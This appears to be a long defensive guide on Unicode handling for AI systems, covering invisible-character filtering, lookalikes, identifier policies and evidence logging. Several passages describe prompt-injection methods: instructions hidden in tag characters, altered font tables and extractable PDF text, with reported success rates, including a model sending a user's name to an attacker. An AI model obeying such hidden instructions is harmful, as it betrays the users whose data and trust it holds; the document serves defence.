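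6. **Reject, remove, mark or pass.** The choice depends on the character, its neighbors and the source of the text. If the system removes anything, it has to normalize again, because an e and an accent that were apart may now be next to each other.
7. **Bound the length again.** Both NFKC and visible markers can make text longer.
8. **Filter.** The text is now in its final form.
9. **Tokenize.** Nothing may change the text between the filter and this step. With an open tokenizer, a developer can test this by turning the tokens back into text and comparing the result with what the filter checked.

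*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends testing whether the filter and the main model treat invisible characters and lookalikes the same way, because the two may have different tokenizers.

#### Extra copies for the filter

The copy in the pseudocode lets the filter find a word that an invisible character has split. The system never sends this copy to the model, so a developer can alter it more heavily than the text itself, for example by applying NFKC or replacing lookalikes with common letters.

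Heavier changes don't always help. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested cleaning on detectors of AI-written text. Invisible characters had caused one detector to falsely flag 98.5% of human writers, and cleaning reduced this to 1.0%. It also restored 97% of the documents byte for byte.

Lookalikes were harder to handle. The full UTS #39 list replaced 98.0% of the substituted characters, compared with 61.8% for a short, hand-picked table, but it didn't restore the detectors' accuracy. It also made four of the nine detectors wrongly flag unaltered human text more often, which the short table did for none. A likely reason for the extra false flags is that the full list also changes ordinary characters, such as the digit 1 to the letter l.

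If the filter is a trained classifier, its developer also has to decide whether to clean the training data. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), another study of AI-text detection, first cleaned text both in training and in use. Cleaning the training data removed the altered examples that the classifier could have learned from, so the final version cleans text only in use.

Some text needs decoding more than once. The input scanner in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a paper on payments by AI agents, caught instructions written with lookalikes, zero-width characters or HTML character codes. It missed instructions in Base64 or URL encoding, which represent text as other ordinary characters. When such encodings are layered, the paper proposes decoding the text repeatedly until it stops changing and scanning it after each pass.

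A system can decode text repeatedly and still follow MITRE's rule against decoding twice if it does the repeated decoding only on a copy. The model receives text decoded once, and the filter also checks the copy for anything the model might decode further.

### What deletion can create

Removing a character after a security check can join its neighbors into a string that the check would have blocked. Davis and Suignard (2014), in *Proposed Update Unicode Technical Report #36*, describe a gateway that checks for the forbidden word "delete". It lets "deXlete" through, where X is a noncharacter, a code point that Unicode reserves for a program's internal use. A later program silently removes the X, which produces "delete" after the only check has run.

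When a program converts between encodings, Davis and Suignard recommend that it substitute the replacement character U+FFFD for anything it can't convert. The Unicode Consortium's *Conformance*, a chapter of the standard itself, still warns that removing noncharacters from outside text can cause security problems. Sivonen (2018), in *Feedback related to taking security considerations into account in informative statements*, called deleting malformed text more dangerous than reporting an error or inserting U+FFFD.

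SEI's *Perform any string modifications before validation* gives code that normalizes the text, replaces noncharacters with U+FFFD and then searches for the forbidden tag. The order is right, but the code replaces too much because it selects a Unicode category that also includes every code point not yet assigned in the program's version of Unicode. Java 8 uses Unicode 6.2, from 2012, so the code would replace all the emoji added since then if it ran on Java 8.

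Replacing a character with U+FFFD works well before text reaches a compiler or database, because U+FFFD has no meaning in their languages and a command containing it usually fails. A language model, however, may still treat "de�lete" as "delete". Replacement stops a later program from forming the exact word, but the filter still needs an extra copy of the text, with the character removed, to find it.

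#### Checking the AWS code

A program that works on whole code points can delete all tag characters in one pass, because deleting them can't create new ones. It has to repeat the deletion when the target is longer than one code point, such as a forbidden word, because the letters on either side of the deleted text may form the word again.

In Java, even a single tag character is longer than one unit. Java stores text as UTF-16, which represents each code point above U+FFFF by two 16-bit numbers called surrogates. The tag character U+E0001 is the pair DB40 DC01. AWS considers this sequence:

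| Step | Stored units |
|---|---|
| Input | DB40 **DB40 DC01** DC01 |
| After removing the tag character in the middle | **DB40 DC01** |

The two leftover surrogates form the same tag character again, so the text still contains it after a single pass. AWS's solution repeats the removal until nothing changes and also deletes unpaired surrogates.

This stops the attack, but the code also deletes some valid characters. It tests for surrogates using only the last 16 bits of each code point, so it mistakes U+1D800, a symbol from a script for writing sign languages, for the surrogate D800 and deletes it. It also deletes the rare Han characters from U+2D800 to U+2DFFF. AWS's Python version tests the whole code point and doesn't have this problem.

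The repetition is unnecessary because deleting the unpaired surrogates leaves only complete characters, which can't combine into new ones. Strict decoding would also stop this input before the removal step.

AWS also suggests a setting for its Bedrock Guardrails service to block tag characters, but the five surrogate pairs it gives as examples all encode variation selectors. The first, DB40 DD41, encodes U+E0141, whereas the tag for the letter A is DB40 DC41. A developer who copies the setting should correct the examples first.

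### Four ways to handle invisible characters

| Method | What it breaks | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Remove every character on a list | Some Persian and Sinhala words, joined emoji, three flags | Characters missing from the list |
| Allow each character only where a script or emoji needs it | Valid uses that the rules don't yet cover | Data hidden in permitted positions |
| Remove characters in the tokenizer | The same text as the first method, and the match between filter and model | Characters missing from the list |
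| Replace characters with a visible marker | Words that contain a marker, and length limits | Anything the model can still work out |

A removal list covers only the tricks its author anticipated. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) tested two text-cleaning programs against attacks on models that choose between labeled answers. One removed zero-width spaces and replaced Cyrillic letters inside Latin words, among other things. The other applied NFKC and removed all format characters, control characters and variation selectors, as well as accents on Latin letters. In one set of tests, the narrow program reduced the effect of Unicode tricks from 34.9 to 23.7 on the paper's scale, and the broad one reduced it to 1.5. But the broad program's author already knew which tricks the test would use, so we can't tell from this result how well the program would handle new ones.

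Counting suspicious characters is gentler than removing them all. Cisco offers a detection rule that triggers only when a text contains more than ten characters from the range that includes the tags. One England flag emoji contains six tags and stays below the threshold, but two in the same message exceed it. A single tag inside the word "funding" would also pass.

An allowlist based on context handles both cases better. It can accept tag characters only in the flags of England, Scotland and Wales, a zero-width joiner only in recognized emoji or scripts that use it, and a zero-width space only between letters of scripts such as Thai and Khmer. The rules take more work to write and need updates for new emoji. They can't catch everything, because zero-width spaces have no visible effect in many places in Thai text, and a pattern of them could carry a message.

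Sources disagree about filtering in the tokenizer. Graves calls it the most robust defense because the hidden text never reaches the model, but *Unvalidated Trust* argues that controls that begin after tokenization begin too late. Removing characters in the tokenizer is useful as a last safeguard, but as the only defense it recreates the "deXlete" problem because it changes the text after the filter has checked it. Graves also recommends targeting the patterns used to hide messages rather than whole categories of characters.

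Replacing hidden characters with a marker leaves evidence in the model's input that they were there, while deleting them does not. The marker should give the number of hidden characters but not their values. Listing every tag character would act like the hints in Graves's tests and give the model the message in a readable form. Human reviewers should still be able to see the values.

A context-based allowlist, with a marker for whatever it doesn't accept, is probably the best default for prose from outside sources. A service that handles only English could reasonably choose removal, which is simpler.

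### One string from start to finish

Suppose a user sends the harmless message "José 👩‍💻 online". The é is stored as e and a separate accent, and "online" contains a zero-width space, perhaps from a web page. The system normalizes text to NFC and replaces unexpected invisible characters with a marker.

| Stage | Text | Code points | Bytes in UTF-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive and save | Not yet decoded | – | 28 |
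| Decode | Jose + U+0301, space, 👩 + U+200D + 💻, space, on + U+200B + line | 17 | 28 |
| Normalize | José, space, 👩 + U+200D + 💻, space, on + U+200B + line | 16 | 27 |
| Find unexpected characters | U+200D is part of an emoji and passes; U+200B is between Latin letters and doesn't | 16 | 27 |
| Make the filter's copy | José 👩‍💻 online | 15 | 24 |
| Mark | José 👩‍💻 on[hidden:1]line | 25 | 34 |
| Filter | Both the marked text and the copy | 25 and 15 | 34 and 24 |
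| Tokenize | The marked text | 25 | 34 |

A privacy filter that lists José with é as one code point now matches the name, and a filter for "online" matches the word in the copy. With a limit of 20 code points, the message would pass the first length check and fail the second. A byte-level tokenizer can produce at most 34 tokens from the result.

If the system removed the zero-width space instead, the model would receive the 15 code points of the copy. Replacing the space with U+FFFD would leave the counts at 16 code points and 27 bytes, because both characters take three bytes in UTF-8.

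### Web pages, tools and the model's own output

Every source of text needs these checks, not only the box where the user types. *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for personal AI assistants, applies one routine to incoming messages, retrieved documents and tool output. It has five steps:

1. Replace ASCII control characters, except tabs, with U+FFFD.
2. Delete bidirectional embeddings, overrides and isolates.
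3. Delete five zero-width characters.
4. Label any line that starts with a role name such as "system:" as user content.
5. Insert a zero-width character before any line of three backticks, so that the text can't close the quoted block around it.

The deletions come before the search for role names, so an invisible character can't hide "system:" from step 4. But the range in step 1 also includes the line feed, which ends a line in most text files. If the code follows the description exactly, it replaces every line break, and the last two steps have only one line to examine. Step 5 relies on an invisible character that any later cleaning would delete. A visible label would be safer.

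**Retrieved pages** need checking after the software has converted HTML to text, because the conversion decodes character codes and may add legitimate bidirectional controls.

**Tool descriptions**, which tell a model what a tool does, are short and rarely change, so a developer can reasonably reject one that contains any unexpected invisible character and ask the supplier to correct it. The check has to run again whenever the description changes.

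**Tool results** often arrive as JSON, so the check should run after the program decodes the escape codes. When a model uses a tool to decode a hidden instruction, as in Graves's tests, the result contains only ordinary letters, so a search for invisible characters would find nothing. The content filter therefore has to check tool results too. Graves suggests flagging programs that convert characters to numbers, though many legitimate programs do that too.

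**Model output** can carry hidden text to a person or another model. AWS's Guardrails setting checks both prompts and responses, but it can only detect or block text, not clean it. *Unvalidated Trust* recommends showing invisible characters as visible codes in generated programs and database queries, and asking for confirmation before releasing the output. If a command goes straight to a tool, the check has to happen before the tool runs it. When output arrives in pieces, the system may need to hold back the last few characters until it knows whether a tag character belongs to a flag emoji.

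### Hidden text made of ordinary characters

A person and a model can receive different text even when every character is ordinary. A font has a table that maps code points to glyphs, and a document can embed its own font. In *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*, Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2025) altered such tables so that a reader saw harmless words where the stored text contained an instruction. None of the checks above would detect this, because the stored text can be plain ASCII.

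Xiong and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-4.1 was the most vulnerable, with success rates of 77% for instructions to promote a company slogan and 80% for political ones. In another test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had access to a user's Gmail account, and direct hidden instructions made it send the user's name to an attacker in 50% of trials. It never sent Social Security or credit card numbers in response to direct instructions, but less obvious wording succeeded in 20% and 30% of trials. None of the 60 antivirus programs the researchers tried detected the altered fonts.

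Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used the same method on newer models in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*. They asked twelve models to review 898 research papers, with and without a hidden request for a positive review. The table gives results for five of the models. Each figure is the share of papers scoring below 8 out of 10 without the request that scored higher with it.

| Model | NeurIPS 2022 papers | ICLR 2023 papers | ICLR 2025 papers |
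|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.4% | 91.9% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.6% | 73.6% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 73.3% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.0% | 13.3% | 8.8% |

Some of the smaller figures may reflect ordinary variation between two reviews. The large gap between model families suggests that training can be very effective against a blunt instruction like this one, but the gap is weaker evidence about subtler requests.

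Hidden text worked best near the top of a document in the 2025 tests, but at the bottom in the 2026 tests of Gemini 3 Flash, so a defender can't rely on checking only the first page.

PDFs allow a similar mismatch without an altered font, because the text that software extracts can differ from what appears on the page. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, an algebra quiz with five visible problems and a sixth that existed only in the extractable text. Both assistants noted that the sixth problem wasn't on the printed quiz but solved it anyway. They did not follow other hidden requests, such as one to identify themselves. Howard ran each assistant only once per version of the quiz, so the results don't establish how often this happens.

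A system can look for such mismatches by comparing the extracted text with OCR of the page. This would catch both altered fonts and hidden problems. But it adds the usual expense and errors of OCR, and it causes false alarms because scanned documents often have an invisible text layer that makes them searchable. The application also needs a rule for handling mismatches, since Howard's assistants noticed one and carried on.

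Character checks also don't catch prompt injection written in ordinary visible text. If a web page contains an instruction for an assistant to forward the user's emails, every character in the instruction is legitimate, so it passes. Only the content filter, the model's training or limits on what the assistant may do can stop it.

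## Why do identifiers, displayed text and evidence need different rules?

Text that reaches a model may also become an account name, appear on someone's screen, or go into a log that an investigator reads later. An identifier has to name exactly one thing, displayed text has to keep its author's meaning without misleading the reader, and evidence has to show exactly what arrived.

No single rule works for identifiers, displayed text and evidence. The table applies three plausible rules to a service where people register usernames and send messages. Case folding, in the last row, converts capital and small letters to one form.

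| Rule for all text | Usernames | Messages on screen | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every character as received | Fails: "José" can become two accounts, one for each encoding of é | Fails: an unclosed bidirectional control can reorder the text after it | Works |
| Apply NFC and mark unexpected invisible characters | Fails: someone can register "pаypаl" with Cyrillic letters | Works, if the software also isolates each message | Fails: nobody can tell which encoding of é arrived |
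| Apply NFKC and case folding, and accept only characters suited to names | Works, with a check for lookalikes | Fails: "m²" becomes "m2", and no message can contain a space | Fails: capitals, the ² and hidden characters are gone |

### Identifiers: one name for one thing

The general profile of UTS #39, in full the General Security Profile for Identifiers, gives every code point a status, either Allowed or Restricted, and at least one type that explains the status. These are some of the types:

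| Type | Status | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended | Allowed | é, Cyrillic а |
| Inclusion | Allowed | The middle dot in Catalan words such as "col·legi" ("school") |
| Limited use | Restricted | Cherokee letters |
| Not NFKC | Restricted | ² and ſ, which NFKC replaces |
| Default ignorable | Restricted | The zero-width space |
| Not XID (outside Unicode's default rules for identifiers) | Restricted | $ |

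Any code point missing from the status file counts as Restricted, so a new character stays out of names until the Consortium allows it.

Few services use the Allowed set as it stands. Hadley and Pournader describe it as a filter on the characters that a service's own syntax supports:

C′ = (C ∩ Allowed) ∪ Exception

C is the set of characters in the syntax, Exception is the set that the service keeps regardless of status, and C′ is the set it accepts. Suppose C contains only Latin a, Cyrillic а, é, ſ, the Cherokee letter Ꮪ and $. Intersecting C with Allowed leaves Latin a, Cyrillic а and é. If the service makes an exception for $, then C′ = {a, а, é, $}.

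Hadley and Pournader also give the hyphen and the full stop as examples of exceptions, although their extract from the status file lists both as Allowed. A developer should check the file before writing a list of exceptions.

The Cyrillic а passes the filter because it is an ordinary letter in a widely used script. The profile reduces possible lookalikes but can't guarantee that names are distinct, so the service needs two further checks.

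The first check compares names after normalization and case folding. UAX #31 separates a display format, which keeps differences such as a full-width Ａ, from a comparison format, which removes them with NFKC and case folding. The second check compares the names' skeletons, which never replace the names.

A service also has to choose which version of the name to compute the skeleton from. Suppose someone applies for "PayPaI", with a capital I at the end:

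| | Existing account | New application |
|---|---|---|
| Name on screen | PayPal | PayPaI |
| Comparison form | paypal | paypai |
| Skeleton of the comparison form | paypal | paypai |
| Skeleton of the name on screen | PayPal | PayPal |

Only the last row shows the likeness. A service that displays names as their owners typed them should therefore compute skeletons from the displayed names.

Showing only the case-folded name would also reveal the lookalike, because "paypai" visibly ends in i. This may be why Davis and Suignard advised case-folded identifiers in the 2025 edition of UTS #39, though the corresponding passage in the 2026 edition omits that advice.

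Not everyone recommends folding. In a message to a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) mailing list, Phillips summarizes the W3C's guidance for people who write web standards. Identifiers that users never see should be printable ASCII and case-insensitive. Other identifiers should allow Unicode and be sensitive to case and normalization, so the two encodings of "José" would be different names.

Exact comparison probably suits a file format better than a website with accounts. Software from many makers has to agree on whether two names in a file match, and exact comparison is the easiest rule to share. Only the website has to compare its own usernames, so it can fold them first. Phillips acknowledges that the guidance doesn't explain how to choose between the two rules. Tool names in an AI system fit the ASCII rule fairly well, because programs and models match them and users rarely type them.

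### Two classes of string on the internet

The standard *PRECIS Framework* (Saint-Andre and Blanchet, 2017), also known as RFC 8264, succeeds Stringprep, the family of procedures that included the one involved in Spotify's account takeovers. It defines two classes of string for internet software. IdentifierClass, for usernames, filenames and chat room names, puts safety ahead of expressiveness, while FreeformClass, for passwords and nicknames, puts expressiveness first.

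| Characters | IdentifierClass | FreeformClass |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary letters and digits of any script | Valid | Valid |
| Printable ASCII other than the space | Valid | Valid |
| Zero-width joiner and non-joiner | Valid in certain contexts | Valid in certain contexts |
| Spaces | Not valid | Valid |
| Symbols and punctuation outside ASCII | Not valid | Valid |
| Characters that NFKC changes, such as ² | Not valid | Valid |
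| Control characters and most ignorable characters | Not valid | Not valid |

The standard's working group kept spaces out of identifiers for several reasons. Many characters look like a space, and programs often don't show spaces at all. On some devices, the space bar can produce a zero-width joiner.

The rules for a string should depend more on its purpose than on whether a person or a machine reads it, as passwords show. Case folding helps a service recognize a username, but it makes a password easier to guess. For a password of eight English letters, ignoring case divides the number of possibilities by 2⁸, or 256. Saint-Andre and Blanchet therefore recommend preserving case in passwords and comparing them case-sensitively.

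FreeformClass is too strict for displayed prose. It excludes control characters, including line breaks, so a message could have only one paragraph. It also excludes the tag characters in the flag of England and the bidirectional controls that some Hebrew sentences need. An AI system that handles documents and chat messages needs a separate policy for them.

Neither class deals with lookalikes. Saint-Andre and Blanchet point out that the Cherokee string ᏚᎢᎵᏋᎢᏋᏒ resembles "STPETER" in some fonts, and that no program can be certain which is the fake. Hadley and Pournader describe rules that let a domain name registry avoid deciding which is fake by treating two characters as variants of each other, so that whichever name is registered first blocks the other.

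### Displayed text: keep it, contain it and make it inspectable

Software that displays someone's message should start from the characters the author wrote. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness", ദൃക്‌സാക്ഷി, needs a zero-width non-joiner to look right, and Hadley and Pournader call the spelling without it incorrect.

Keeping the characters doesn't mean letting them affect the rest of the screen. An email program usually shows a sender's name next to the address. In this example, capital letters again stand for Hebrew, so AB is a Hebrew name:

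| | Text |
|---|---|
| Stored order | `"AB" <15k@example.com>` |
| Displayed without isolation | `"15> "BAk@example.com>` |
| Displayed with each part isolated | `"BA" <15k@example.com>` |

As in `x + AB == 15`, the number follows Hebrew text and joins the right-to-left run. The 15 then moves out of the address and the Hebrew name appears in its place, even though the text contains no bidirectional controls. Hadley and Pournader suggest putting bidirectional isolates around each part to prevent this.

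An extra isolate terminator (U+2069) inside the sender's name would end the isolation early, so the program should remove any extra ones from the copy it displays.

The program should also offer a view that reveals hidden characters, for example by showing a word split by a zero-width space as `on[U+200B]line`. Someone who has to approve an agent's command should see this view by default, though most readers of ordinary messages will never need it.

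### The line that existing standards draw

UTS #39 applies different rules to two parts of the same email address. In `"Joey" <joe31834@gmail.com>`, the local part (the text before the @ sign) helps determine where the message goes. The quoted name is only for people to read.

| | Local part (joe31834) | Quoted name ("Joey") |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization | NFKC | NFC |
| Scripts | Within a restriction level that the service chooses | Any mixture |
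| Digits | One number system | No rule |
| Symbols and emoji outside ASCII | No | Yes |
| Bidirectional controls | None | Only the three directional marks |
| Nonspacing marks | No separate limit | At most four in a row, and never the same mark twice in a row |

The quoted name can't contain embeddings, overrides or isolates because they could affect the order of text outside the quotation marks. The directional marks don't have that lasting effect.

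This profile protects people more than it protects AI assistants. The rules for the quoted name don't exclude tag characters, so a sender could follow the rules and still hide an instruction in the name. An assistant that reads email also needs the checks for invisible characters.

An agent can compare case-folded email addresses to find possible duplicates in a contact list, but it should send mail to each address exactly as the owner gave it. Hadley and Pournader note that some mail servers treat mark@macchiato.com and Mark@macchiato.com as the same address, and that a program has no way to find out whether a particular server does.

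UTS #55 makes a similar distinction between names and quoted text in program code. It recommends that case-sensitive programming languages compare names in NFC, and that case-insensitive languages compare them with NFKC and case folding. But it says languages shouldn't silently normalize string literals (quoted text).

One reason is that a test may depend on the exact encoding of quoted text. Suppose a developer tests whether a filter recognizes both encodings of é by putting each one in a quoted string. If the language normalized the strings, both tests would use the same encoding, and the developer wouldn't find out if the filter missed the other one.

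Leroy and Davis also mention a stricter option, where a programming language accepts only names that are already normalized. They warn that some keyboards and other input methods produce unnormalized text, so a programmer could get an error for typing normally. Accepting the name and comparing its normalized form avoids these errors and is just as safe.

### Evidence: exactly what arrived

*Digital Evidence Preservation* (Guttman, White and Walraven, 2022), a guide for police evidence units from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends hashing evidence as close to collection as possible. A hash is a short value computed from a file's bytes. With a secure method such as SHA-256, changing a single bit gives a completely different hash.

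The word "café" shows why this matters for Unicode. It can take five or six bytes in UTF-8:

| | é as one code point | e and a separate accent |
|---|---|---|
| On screen | café | café |
| Bytes | 63 61 66 C3 A9 | 63 61 66 65 CC 81 |
| Number of bytes | 5 | 6 |
| Sum of the bytes | 662 | 732 |
| Bytes after NFC | 63 61 66 C3 A9 | 63 61 66 C3 A9 |

A real hash is far more complicated than a sum, but it also depends only on the bytes, so the two versions have different hashes.

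If a system hashes the six bytes but stores the five-byte NFC version, a later check will fail, and the log will look as if someone had tampered with it. If the system normalizes first and then hashes, the check will succeed, but the log won't show that the accent arrived as a separate code point, which could be why a filter missed the word.

The hash needs protection too, because someone who can change both a record and its hash can edit the record and compute a new hash to match. Guttman and colleagues therefore recommend storing hashes where people with access to the evidence can't alter them. They accept the older methods MD5 and SHA-1 when necessary but warn that someone could use them to create two versions of a file with the same hash. A new logging system has no reason to use either method.

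SWGDE's *Data Integrity Within Computer Forensics*, from a working group on digital evidence, also calls for hashing the original data when an examiner copies it. Opening a file doesn't change the hash of its contents, so an investigator can read a raw record without changing its hash. The document says that merely accessing a file changes the hash, which can be true of the hash of a whole drive, because the computer may record the time of access there.

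Raw bytes aren't enough to reconstruct what a model received. A useful record also contains the following:

| Item | Reason to keep it |
|---|---|
| Declared encoding | The bytes C3 A9 mean é in UTF-8 but Ã© in Latin-1 |
| Hash and hashing method | They show whether the bytes have changed since collection |
| Normalization form and Unicode version | Another version may handle newer characters differently |
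| Tokenizer and its version | It determines how the text was split and whether it changed again |
| Tokens, or the final text sent to the model | The provider may later replace or withdraw the tokenizer |

Investigators should also record the settings of their search tools. NIST's *Digital Investigation Techniques* (2022) notes that two examiners may find different subsets of the relevant information because there are often several ways to search. Two investigators who search the same log for "café", one with normalization and one without, could correctly report different numbers of messages.

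Raw bytes are hard to read, so the system should also generate an escaped view that replaces unusual characters with visible codes. The six-byte version might appear as `cafe\u0301`. The view has to show each backslash in the original as two, or a message containing the literal text `\u0301` would look the same as one containing the accent.

Guttman and colleagues similarly recommend keeping evidence in the file format that contains the most data, and adding a copy in an open format if the first is proprietary. For text, the raw bytes contain the most data and the escaped view is the readable copy. An investigator can always regenerate the view from the bytes, but can't recover the original bytes from a view that omits the encoding or replaces faulty bytes.

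### Prompt logs, incident reports and evaluations

The NIST guidance is for police work, but the same principles apply to the records that AI developers keep.

A **prompt log** should store each piece of a prompt separately, with its source. An application may combine a system prompt, a user's question and three web pages into one string before the model reads it. If the log contains only that string, an investigator may not be able to tell which page contained a hidden instruction. Some pieces may not be valid text, and a JSON string can't hold arbitrary bytes, so the log can store them in Base64, which takes about a third more space, or in separate files.

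An incident report should include the raw text as an attached file, with its hash, and list the important code points in the report itself. Text pasted into the report may lose its invisible characters. In tests by Li and colleagues, many of these characters disappeared when people copied text from a PDF. Pasting can also be dangerous if the characters survive, because an AI assistant that summarizes the report would receive any instruction hidden in them.

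An **evaluation record** has to show that the test reached the model intact. If the program that loads the questions removes tag characters, a model will appear to resist every instruction hidden in them. Comparing a hash of each question in the dataset with a hash taken just before the question is sent to the model would reveal the change, but not any change the provider makes afterward. Normalization can also spoil a test that compares the two forms of é, because it makes the two questions identical.

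### What raw records cost

Storing text is a modest problem. A service that receives a million messages a day, averaging 2,000 bytes each, needs 2 gigabytes a day for the raw text and 32 megabytes for SHA-256 hashes. Conversations can take much more, because many applications resend the whole history with each new message. If every turn adds the same amount of text, logging each of 50 requests in full stores 1,275 turns' worth of text instead of 50. The log can avoid this by storing each piece once and referring to it by its hash.

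Privacy is a stronger objection. If a filter removes the name José before a message reaches the model, the raw log still contains it, and the developer can't delete it without changing the hash. Guttman and colleagues describe a similar problem with whole-disk copies, where evidence managers have no practical way to remove selected material. They also advise skepticism about anonymization, since people can reverse many of the techniques.

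Message logs are easier to manage than disks if the developer plans ahead. Hashing each message separately lets the developer delete one without affecting the others. Encryption and access limits reduce the harm from a leak. A fixed retention period, with an exception for messages that belong to an incident, keeps old messages from piling up, but a short period may destroy the evidence before anyone notices an attack.

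Deleting a message but keeping its hash doesn't always protect the writer. If the message was only a name, anyone with the hash could compute the hashes of common names and look for a match. A keyed hash, which also depends on a secret value, prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

**Feeding raw logs to a model** can repeat the original attack. An AI agent investigating an incident would read the same hidden instruction, perhaps with more access than the first model had. Log text should therefore go through the same checks as a web page before a model reads it.

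The escaped view isn't safe to give a model either, because it spells out the hidden characters. The model should get only the marker showing how many there are. If the developer wants a model to interpret the message itself, that model should have no tools that could carry out the instruction.

### The burden on some languages

Strict identifier rules don't affect everyone equally. An English speaker can usually write a name in ASCII, while a Persian speaker may need a non-joiner that the general profile restricts. Saint-Andre and Blanchet acknowledge that allowing only ASCII is often the safest choice, but call this "unfortunate".

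A service can reduce the burden by accepting the two joiners in the contexts that UTS #39 permits. The check takes little time because the characters are rare. However, the rules permit joiners in many Tamil sequences, although Tamil uses one in only one case. Most of the other sequences look the same without a joiner. Hadley and Pournader suggest that a service with knowledge of the script allow only the one case that Tamil uses.

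Some proposed restrictions would do more harm than good. Excluding combining marks from names would prevent tall stacks of accents, but Leroy and Davis advise against it for programming languages because Indian scripts use combining marks as vowel signs.

Saint-Andre and Blanchet recommend that a service accept only a very small number of scripts, such as those its administrators understand. This makes names easier to manage, but it prevents people from using their own script if the staff can't read it. A service with users around the world has more reason to hire reviewers or rely on automatic checks.

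Another option is to give each user a restricted username for signing in and a separate display name with the correct spelling. This works well when other people rarely see the username. If the username appears in every link and mention, the user still has to go by a transliterated name, so the service should allow the user's own script in usernames too and rely on the check for lookalikes.

### The three policies side by side

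| | Identifiers | Displayed text | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Name exactly one thing | Keep the author's meaning without misleading the reader | Show exactly what arrived |
| What to store | The name, a comparison form and a skeleton | The author's text | Raw bytes, encoding, hash, software versions and what the model received |
| Normalization | NFKC and case folding for comparing usernames | NFC at most | None on the original |
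| Accepted characters | C′, with declared exceptions for particular languages | Nearly all | All, including faulty bytes |
| Invisible characters | Only joiners, in contexts that need them | Keep those with a legitimate use and mark the rest | Keep all of them and show them in an escaped view |
| Bidirectional text | No controls; compare names in display order | Isolate each piece of outside text | Keep the stored order |
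| Lookalikes | Reject or review names with matching skeletons | Leave the text alone; warn about misleading links and addresses | Record the code points |
| Main risk | Excluding legitimate names | Missing a new trick | Exposing private or harmful text |
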